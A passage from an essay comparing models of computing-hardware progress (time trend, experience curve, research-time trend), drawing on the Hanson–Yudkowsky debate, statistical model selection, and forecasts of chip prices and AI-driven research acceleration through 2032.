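When uploads do the research, the time trend still has the fewest parameters, but its forecast would be the same if the uploads did nothing. The experience curve gives no forecast by itself, because it needs production figures for an economy that has never existed. Of the two models that respond to the change, the research-time trend has half as many parameters. It has one parameter that the time trend lacks, the uploads' starting speed, which is easy to miss because Yudkowsky set it equal to human speed. If uploads started at a tenth of human speed and did all the research, his equation would reach infinity after almost 22 years instead of 26 months.

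The ranking would be different if a government bought enough chips to double cumulative production. The experience curve would need only its two parameters and the size of the order to predict the effect, while the research-time trend would also need a new law relating orders to research.

The last column matters more than the numbers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* openly lists several of its assumptions, including that robots keep pace and that chip technology has not reached its physical limits, and ends the list with "Etcetera". None of these assumptions adds a symbol to the equation, so counting symbols favours models that leave assumptions out of their equations.

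Every usable model neglects almost everything and makes false assumptions, so Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, suggests that it is better to ask which of these omissions and assumptions would mislead us most. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had neglected AIs' ability to expand and redesign their own minds, which he thought would matter much more than their speed or number. Hanson said that his framework covered this, since one could treat improved parts of minds as products to buy and sell, and that he and Yudkowsky had been debating how easily AIs could improve those parts. The question thus led them back to their original disagreement, which was about machines rather than the number of terms in an equation.

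### Letting statistics do the counting

Statisticians have a precise way to penalize a model for its parameters. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, introduces the problem with a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. We could say that it arrives at about 12:00, or that it cycles through exactly those three times. The cycle fits the data perfectly, but few people would predict 11:58 for the fourth day.

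The Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, gives each model the score

log L − d

L is the probability that the model, with its best-fitting parameters, assigns to the data, and d is the number of parameters. Higher scores are better. In large samples, a needless parameter raises log L by half a unit on average because it fits some of the noise, and it lowers log L by half a unit on average on new data from the same source. Subtracting one unit per parameter corrects for both effects.

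The time trend and the experience curve have the same number of parameters, so their penalties cancel. The difference in score is n·ln(σ₁/σ₂), where n is the number of yearly changes and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations that the two models leave unexplained. For transistors, n is 37 and the standard deviations are 0.240 for the time trend and 0.226 for the experience curve. The experience curve therefore scores better by about 2.2 units, which corresponds to odds of nine to one. For laser diodes, the odds are roughly four to one in favor of the time trend. These odds overstate the evidence if good and bad years cluster, as they seem to.

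Like the hindcasts, the criterion does not penalize a model for needing production figures. It also cannot distinguish the time trend from the research-time trend, because the two give identical predictions for the past and would score equally however long the record was.

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, used Akaike's result to defend simplicity in science more generally. Philosophers had traditionally held that data alone cannot determine which kind of curve to fit, so people must rely on prior beliefs, background theory or a taste for simplicity. Forster and Sober argued that data can support the choice, because we can use them to estimate how accurately each kind of curve will predict. On this view, people should prefer a simpler theory when it will predict better, not because nature is simple.

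Norton thinks Forster and Sober went too far in extending this argument to cases such as the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, where random error was not the main issue. Akaike's correction works only if the data come from a random process, there are enough of them, and the true process is among those the model allows. Norton points out that the last condition fails for at least one model whenever the rivals have no hypothesis in common. In his view, an appeal to simplicity is really an appeal to background facts like these.

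Norton's objection applies strongly to Hanson and Yudkowsky. Akaike's score estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same process that produced the old data. When uploads replace human engineers, the process changes, and a good score no longer means the model will forecast well. Norton also notes that false theories can predict well. The Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone correctly predicted fertile and barren seasons. A time trend can likewise forecast chip prices for decades without identifying what causes them to fall.

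Simplicity can also be measured in ways other than counting parameters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* covers six approaches, including how long a theory takes to state, how easily it can be tested, and how much information it contains. The time trend is the shortest to state. It is also highly testable, since any lasting change of pace counts against it, and it has already failed this test for CPUs.

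According to *State of the field*, many philosophers give a theory more credit for fitting evidence that its creators did not use to build it. Moore's 1965 forecast earned such credit over the following decade. Hanson chose his learning exponents to reproduce growth already observed, and Yudkowsky took his doubling time from the existing trend, so neither model earns credit for matching the past.

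The other standard is whether different kinds of evidence give the same value for a parameter, as the motions of the Moon and the planets did for Newton's law of gravitation. Neither the experience exponent nor the annual rate of decline appears to be constant in this way. The experience exponent is 0.85 for transistors, about 0.44 for recent AI chips, 0.32 for the average generation of DRAM and about 0.12 for Nvidia's H100 and H200. The annual rate of decline is about 0.50 for transistors but 0.03 for CPUs since 2015.

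### What the data rule out

A theory can fit the data and still contain untested parts. In *Underconstrained Abstractions* (2008), Yudkowsky gave the example of economic growth models in which people create ideas by combining existing ones, perhaps three at a time. A hundred ideas allow 161,700 combinations of three, and a thousand allow about 166 million, so there are soon far more possible ideas than people to explore them. According to Yudkowsky, the rest of each model uses only this surplus of ideas. Evidence of a surplus would support any theory that includes one, and would not show that people combine ideas three at a time.

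He thought the same about Moore's law. The data could describe progress over calendar time, the returns on exponentially growing investment, or the work of researchers who think at a certain rate. A theory about the past can also be applied to the future in more than one way. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the trend in computing power to estimate when machines would match the human brain, which he put at ten trillion calculations per second. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, a $1,000 computer reaches any given power about 20 years after a $10 million one. Someone who accepts both the trend and Moravec's estimate for the brain must still decide which date matters.

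Hanson asked what followed from this and whether Yudkowsky thought growth economics was no better than any other source of ideas. The challenge is fair because Yudkowsky's choice of thinking time is just as underconstrained.

Yudkowsky later proposed a more useful way to compare theories. Each side would write down how much progress it expects from a given investment, then state which versions of that relationship are already ruled out by the historical record. This would penalise theories for being vague instead of for being long. Bloom and colleagues' data, for example, are evidence against any theory in which a constant number of researchers could have maintained the pace of chip improvement.

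### When people change what they do

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy can fail under another because people adapt. The economist Steven Landsburg illustrates this with American football, where a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards. Records of what teams do on third down are a poor guide to what they would do if the league abolished the fourth, since the third would then be their last chance.

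The Lucas critique applies to learning curves because the exponent partly reflects what companies choose to do with their experience. If a government guaranteed chip makers their costs plus a fixed profit, production would rise, but the companies would have less reason to turn experience into lower costs. An exponent estimated from competitive markets could then overstate the savings. Similarly, an elasticity of demand measured while people bought computers for offices and homes may not hold when companies buy them to do the work of employees.

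Yudkowsky's model is partly an answer to this kind of criticism. He replaced calendar time with thinking time, which is closer to a cause, hoping the relationship would still hold. But with each year of thinking, chip companies also increased their research effort by about 7 percent. For uploads running at 64 times human speed to match that growth in each year of thinking, their number would have to grow about 70-fold in one calendar year. If their number stayed constant, each successive year of thinking would achieve less, although this would delay the infinite limit only slightly.

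Adding detail to a model does not fully protect it from the Lucas critique. The experience curve with demand includes buyers explicitly, but their behaviour in it is still based on past habits. To predict how people or uploads would adapt, a modeller must describe what they want and what they can do, which adds more assumptions.

### Testing models on histories that never happened

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, proposed testing a trend by imagining histories in which the data behind the forecast were different but the outcome was the same, or the reverse. If either kind of history is easy to imagine, the link between the data and the forecast is probably weak.

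Armstrong applied this to another of Hanson's forecasts, which used the intervals between past economic revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next one would come. Farming might have begun much earlier if there had been better crops and more domesticable animals, and that would change the forecast without making brains any easier to copy. Humans might also have evolved from a hibernating species whose brains were easy to preserve and scan, which could have made uploads possible by the 1970s without changing the economic record. Armstrong concluded that the forecast was fragile. He found it much harder to think of a small change that would have stopped Moore's law, so he judged the law resilient.

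Others objected that the test measures imagination, since people can imagine impossible things and fail to imagine real ones. Someone else said Armstrong was being lenient with Moore's law, because it would not have survived an asteroid that killed half the world's population in 1985. Another objection was that Moore's law was supported by about 25 doublings while Hanson had only a few revolutions to draw on, so the difference in resilience might come entirely from the amount of data.

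A more serious problem is that a law can do well on this test just because we don't know what causes it. Armstrong admitted that nobody really knew what caused Moore's law, so nobody could say which change would break it. Knowing more makes it easier to identify such changes, and they don't have to be as drastic as an asteroid impact. If the industry hadn't adopted a shared roadmap in the 1990s, new generations of chips might have kept arriving every three years instead of every two. Clock speeds would probably have stalled ten years earlier if Dennard scaling had failed that much sooner.

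The test is still useful for finding hidden assumptions, because anyone who objects to an imagined history has to state a condition that the model left out. For example, a defender of the time trend who says that of course the factories must stay open has added a condition about production.

### Averaging instead of choosing

A forecaster who cannot choose a model can use several, giving each a weight that reflects how likely it is to be right. The probability of an outcome is then

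probability = Σ (weight of model × probability of the outcome under that model)

Someone following the 2008 debate asked why Hanson and Yudkowsky did not simply do this. The same person suggested that one reason for the academic norm Hanson was defending is that it stops people from picking a model because its conclusion is exciting.

One way to weight the models is by their Akaike scores. If the time trend and the experience curve are the only candidates, the experience curve gets about 90 percent of the weight for transistors and 20 percent for laser diodes. If business continues as usual, the weighting makes little difference to the transistor forecast because the two models' predictions are so close.

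The changed world is harder, because the time trend and the research-time trend have identical scores. Past prices cannot change the weights, so the weights depend entirely on prior beliefs about what causes progress. Hanson warned against setting them by counting how many possible models predict explosive growth. He imagined a company that finds that half of all possible models of its market do so, and asks for a million dollars on the grounds that even a 0.1 percent chance of billions in profit would justify it. He objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. The number of explosive models someone can write down is little evidence of how often explosive growth happens. Yudkowsky replied that companies such as Microsoft and Google do exist, so no universal law prevents rapid growth. Both points are compatible with giving explosive models a small but nonzero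 weight.

A model with little weight can still dominate an average. Suppose uploads take over at human speed when computers are doubling in speed every 18 months. Two years later, computers are 2.5 times as fast under the time trend and 13 times as fast under the research-time trend. With 90 percent of the weight on the time trend, the average is 3.6, which neither model predicts. Two months after that, the research-time trend reaches infinity, and so does the average, however little weight that trend has. Physical limits would keep the true figure finite, but the average would then depend mostly on where the forecaster placed those limits. It is more informative to report a 10 percent chance that computers become more than ten times as fast within two years.

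## What does each model predict for the coming years?

If the boom in AI chip production continues, the time trend and the experience curve predict almost the same hardware prices for the end of 2032. If annual output stops growing, the time trend still predicts that a dollar will buy about eleven times as much computing as at the end of 2026, while the experience curve predicts only twice as much.

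### Three production paths

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has recently grown 49 percent a year, which halves the cost of computing about every 1.7 years. To compare the models fairly, we can fit both to this rate. The time trend then has m = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40. The experience curve keeps the exponent that matches the boom so far, w = ln 1.49/ln 2.5 ≈ 0.435, or a learning rate of 26 percent.

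The experience curve also needs a starting total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million of these by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled during the year. That implies sales of about 13.3 million in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, that year's sales would be 33.3 million and the year-end total would be 53.3 million.

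If output stays at 33.3 million a year, six more years add 200 million and bring the total to 253.3 million, 4.75 times the starting figure. Under learning by doing, performance per dollar then rises by a factor of 4.75^0.435 ≈ 2.0. The time trend predicts a factor of 1.49^6 ≈ 10.9 regardless of output. The table shows this path and two others, with output in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column attributes half of the recent rate of progress to time and half to experience, as the wartime evidence suggests for munitions.

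| Output from 2027 | Output in 2032 | Total sold by end of 2032 | Gain per dollar, time trend | Gain per dollar, experience curve | Gain per dollar, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 8,100 | 13,600 | 10.9 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| Grows 10% a year | 59 | 336 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Constant | 33 | 253 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

If output stays constant, each doubling of experience takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 1.6 years, the next 3.2 and the one after that 6.4. Each doubling still cuts the cost by 26 percent, so the annual gain in performance per dollar falls from 24 percent in 2027 to 6 percent in 2032. Halving the cost takes a little over six years, and halving it again takes another 31.

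If output grows by 10 percent a year, performance per dollar is only slightly higher by 2032 than if output stays constant, because cumulative output is already large compared with annual output. With 10 percent growth, performance per dollar eventually rises by a steady rate of about 4 percent a year, whereas with constant output the annual gain keeps shrinking towards zero.

If buyers spent the same amount every year, output would still grow, because the same money buys more computing power as chips improve. The experience curve would then predict a gain of about 2.4 by 2032, more than on the 10 percent path.

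The prediction from learning by doing also depends on whether output is measured in chips or computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the number of TPU chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. If manufacturers learn from the number of chips they make, measuring output in computing power overstates their experience. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses a growth rate of 1.65-fold a year for chip production. With that rate, the exponent needed to match recent progress rises to 0.80, and holding the number of chips constant gives a gain of 2.6 by 2032 instead of 2.0, which is still far below the time trend.

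Production has not yet slowed enough to test these predictions. Epoch AI finds some signs of slower growth since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Policy and shocks

Only the experience curve predicts that an investment slump or a legal limit on chip production would slow improvement. If nobody made AI chips in 2027 and the boom then resumed where it had stopped, experience would be one year behind schedule, and the gain by the end of 2032 would be 7.5 instead of 11.1. A permanent limit at half of 2026's output would reduce the gain to 1.6.

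A production limit would reduce the supply of computing power under either model. If output were held at half of 2026's level, companies would have sold about 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2032, compared with 13.6 billion if the boom continued. The models differ only on whether the limit would also make each chip worse value. Someone who wants to slow AI by limiting chips can therefore expect some effect even if the time trend is right, and a larger one if manufacturers learn from production.

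The benefit of subsidising chip purchases depends on how fast private output grows, as well as on which model is right. Suppose governments bought an extra 53 million H100-equivalents in 2027, as many as companies had sold by the end of 2026. The experience curve predicts that chips would be 8 percent cheaper in 2032 than without the purchase if private output stayed constant, but only 0.2 percent cheaper if the boom continued, because the extra order would be tiny compared with everything made since. Under the time trend, the purchase would not lower the price.

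The two models also differ on how quickly rules based on computing power would need updating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Suppose the hardware needed to reach such a threshold costs $1 billion at the end of 2026. Six years later it would cost about $91 million on the time trend, but $510 million on the experience curve with constant output. Regulators would have to watch many more companies if the time trend held. In both cases, better software would let developers achieve more while staying below the threshold.

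The time trend predicts that a slump in sales will not slow progress. This is hard to believe over more than a few years, even if factories learn little from making chips, because chip companies pay for research out of sales.

### Limits that neither formula contains

Both formulas let the cost of computing fall towards zero, but Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), includes a ceiling. By default, a dollar of hardware can never perform more than 10²³ operations a year, about 100,000 times as many as in 2025. The estimate comes from the greatest energy efficiency that today's type of transistor might reach, and it could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, it would reach the default ceiling in about 29 years.

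In the model, progress slows well before that. The growth rate is multiplied by

(log H_max − log H)/(log H_max − log H₀)

where H is the number of operations a dollar buys, H₀ is its starting value and H_max is the ceiling. Once hardware is about 300 times better, it has covered half the distance on a logarithmic scale, and the growth rate has fallen by half. Adding this factor to the time trend lowers the six-year gain from 10.9 to 8.7, or to 7.6 if the ceiling is only 1,000 times the starting value. Over that period, the ceiling makes much less difference than the choice between time and experience.

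Heat also limits computing, so *GATE* caps the world's total at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, based on using 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates. Even the boom path would reach only about two millionths of that by 2032.

Money would run out much sooner. If output grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows by 49 percent, spending must rise by 68 percent a year, or about 22-fold in six years. Epoch AI expected total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world GDP. Twenty-two times that would be about a fifth of today's world GDP. The boom path, the only one of the three on which the two models agree, is therefore implausible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

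Rapid expansion can also raise costs, the opposite of what learning by doing predicts. In *GATE*, buyers pay more for each unit of computing power when the stock grows quickly, because factories and specialised equipment take time to build. A chip factory takes about two years from the start of construction to production. With the model's default settings, adding computing power at a rate of 100 percent of the existing stock per year costs ten times as much per unit as adding it very slowly.

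The default penalty looks too steep for chips. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, yet Epoch AI found that buyers got 91 percent more performance per dollar than in 2024. Part of the penalty may fall on power supplies and buildings. The idea of a penalty is still sound, and the shortage of memory chips during the boom is an example. An experience curve fitted to several calm years could easily miss such a penalty.

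Koomey sees room for further progress in making switches smaller and in the higher layers of computing, such as software. He thinks this will require changes in technology, organisation and business models. Neither the passage of time nor greater cumulative production guarantees those changes.

### How AI forecasts treat hardware

AI forecasts need an assumption about hardware because they estimate how much computing developers will be able to afford. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimated the computing needed to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later published Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff", the period between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *GATE* builds on both. Forethought, a research organisation, studies whether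 AI that does AI research would make progress accelerate.

| Forecast | What drives hardware progress | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Time | Performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years |
| AI 2027 | Time, with a separate forecast of production | Chip efficiency grows 1.35-fold a year |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Research spending | Each doubling of cumulative spending gives about five doublings of performance per dollar |
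| *GATE* | Research spending, up to a ceiling | Returns to spending of 0.14, growing difficulty of 0.0769 |
| Forethought's software analysis | Nothing, since hardware is held fixed | None |
| Forethought's chip feedback loops | Research for chip technology, and factory output for chip production | Probabilities instead of rates |

None of the rates in the table comes from production experience.

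Cotra uses the generalised Moore's law to project hardware progress. She also assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would grow by only 3 percent a year once it passed about $200 billion. From then on, effective computing (hardware and software combined) would grow tenfold every 3.9 years. Replacing her hardware rate with the recent doubling time of 1.7 years shortens this to 3.2 years. That change is modest compared with the uncertainty about how much computing transformative AI needs. *GATE* uses a range from Cotra's report that spans eight orders of magnitude.

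Davidson replaced the trend with research. His rule has the same form as Wright's law, with research spending in place of units produced:

performance per dollar = constant × (cumulative research spending)^5

Cumulative spending had recently been growing by about 5 percent a year, which implies that performance per dollar doubles roughly every three years. Davidson expected annual spending to grow by about 17 percent a year once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential. Growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10 percent a year, because the total includes all past spending. Under the rule, performance per dollar would increase by a factor of 8.2 over the first six years, compared with 3.7 if annual spending stayed constant.

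In a simple version of the model without automation, takeoff lasts about eight years. Without any hardware progress, it would take about 13 years, but better software and higher spending would still complete it. Davidson guessed that world spending on computing would double about every three years. Spending on AI chips has since grown much faster, and so has their performance per dollar. The research rule could still hold, because research may also have grown faster than he expected.

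*GATE*'s equation resembles the research model for transistor counts, with an exponent added to research spending. Without the ceiling, it is

growth rate of H = θ·H^(−φ)·R^λ

where R is annual research spending, θ is a constant, φ = 0.0769 measures how quickly progress gets harder, and λ = 0.14 measures the returns to spending. Hardware improves by 27.5 percent a year at the start. Doubling research spending multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, an increase of only about 10 percent. The exponent is low partly because the model assumes that 1 percent more money provides only about 0.35 percent more research labour.

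This makes hardware much less responsive to money than in Davidson's rule, although *GATE*'s estimate of φ comes from his work. If the annual research budget doubled and then stayed constant, Davidson's rule would raise the six-year gain from 3.7 to 10.5. *GATE*'s equation, ignoring the ceiling, would raise it from 4.7 to 5.5. Two forecasts that both attribute progress to research can therefore differ as sharply on the effect of a research subsidy as the time trend and the experience curve differ on the effect of a production limit. The range across *GATE*'s permitted settings is wider still, since 1 percent faster growth in spending could speed up long-run hardware progress by anything from 0.06 to 100 percentage points.

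### Feedback through software, technology and factories

Forethought analyzed whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate, with hardware held fixed. It estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and concludes that AI systems doing the research could plausibly create much more advanced ones within months.

The choice of hardware model hardly matters to an explosion that fast, because on the time trend six months of progress gives buyers only 22 percent more computing for their money. Ord likewise treats computing power as constant in his model, where AI research labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, because he assumes that software improves much faster. But if a software explosion stalled for lack of computing power to run experiments, the price and supply of chips would matter again.

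In a separate analysis, Forethought estimates the probability that each of three feedback loops would be enough by itself to sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design and manufacture of chips, which lets people run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps to build more factories, and their chips run more AI.

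The production loop doesn't need learning by doing, because a second, identical factory doubles the supply of chips even if neither factory ever gets cheaper to run. The loop would be stronger if production did lower costs. The loop is closer to Hanson's main model, in which the economy invests in machine workers while their price follows a fixed trend. It may get the highest probability because copying a factory takes fewer new ideas than improving a chip. It would also be the slowest to start, because factories take years to build.

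These loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. A forecast that treats hardware progress as a fixed trend leaves out hardware's part in this feedback.

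### AI in chip design

Computers have helped to design better computers for decades. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives chip-design tools as an example of a feedback loop in past technology. The historical trend therefore already includes some help from these tools. To raise the trend, AI would have to contribute more than each past generation of tools did.

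Davidson's model gives a rough idea of how much more. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). Running many AIs on the automated tasks can raise this multiplier to at most 1/(1 − x)³, given his best guess about bottlenecks. Automating 20 percent of the tasks would therefore multiply output by between 1.25 and 1.95. Under his rule for hardware, with constant human effort, the six-year gain would be between 4.9 and 10 instead of 3.7.

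Those figures include no delay before better research reaches buyers. Davidson's full model adds one, because new chips sometimes need a new or upgraded factory. It also assumes that some research tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

Moore's law does not account for AI speeding up chip design, and Wright's law does so only if better designs lead to more production. If AI did speed up chip design during the current boom, someone fitting Wright's law could mistakenly attribute the resulting progress to production experience.
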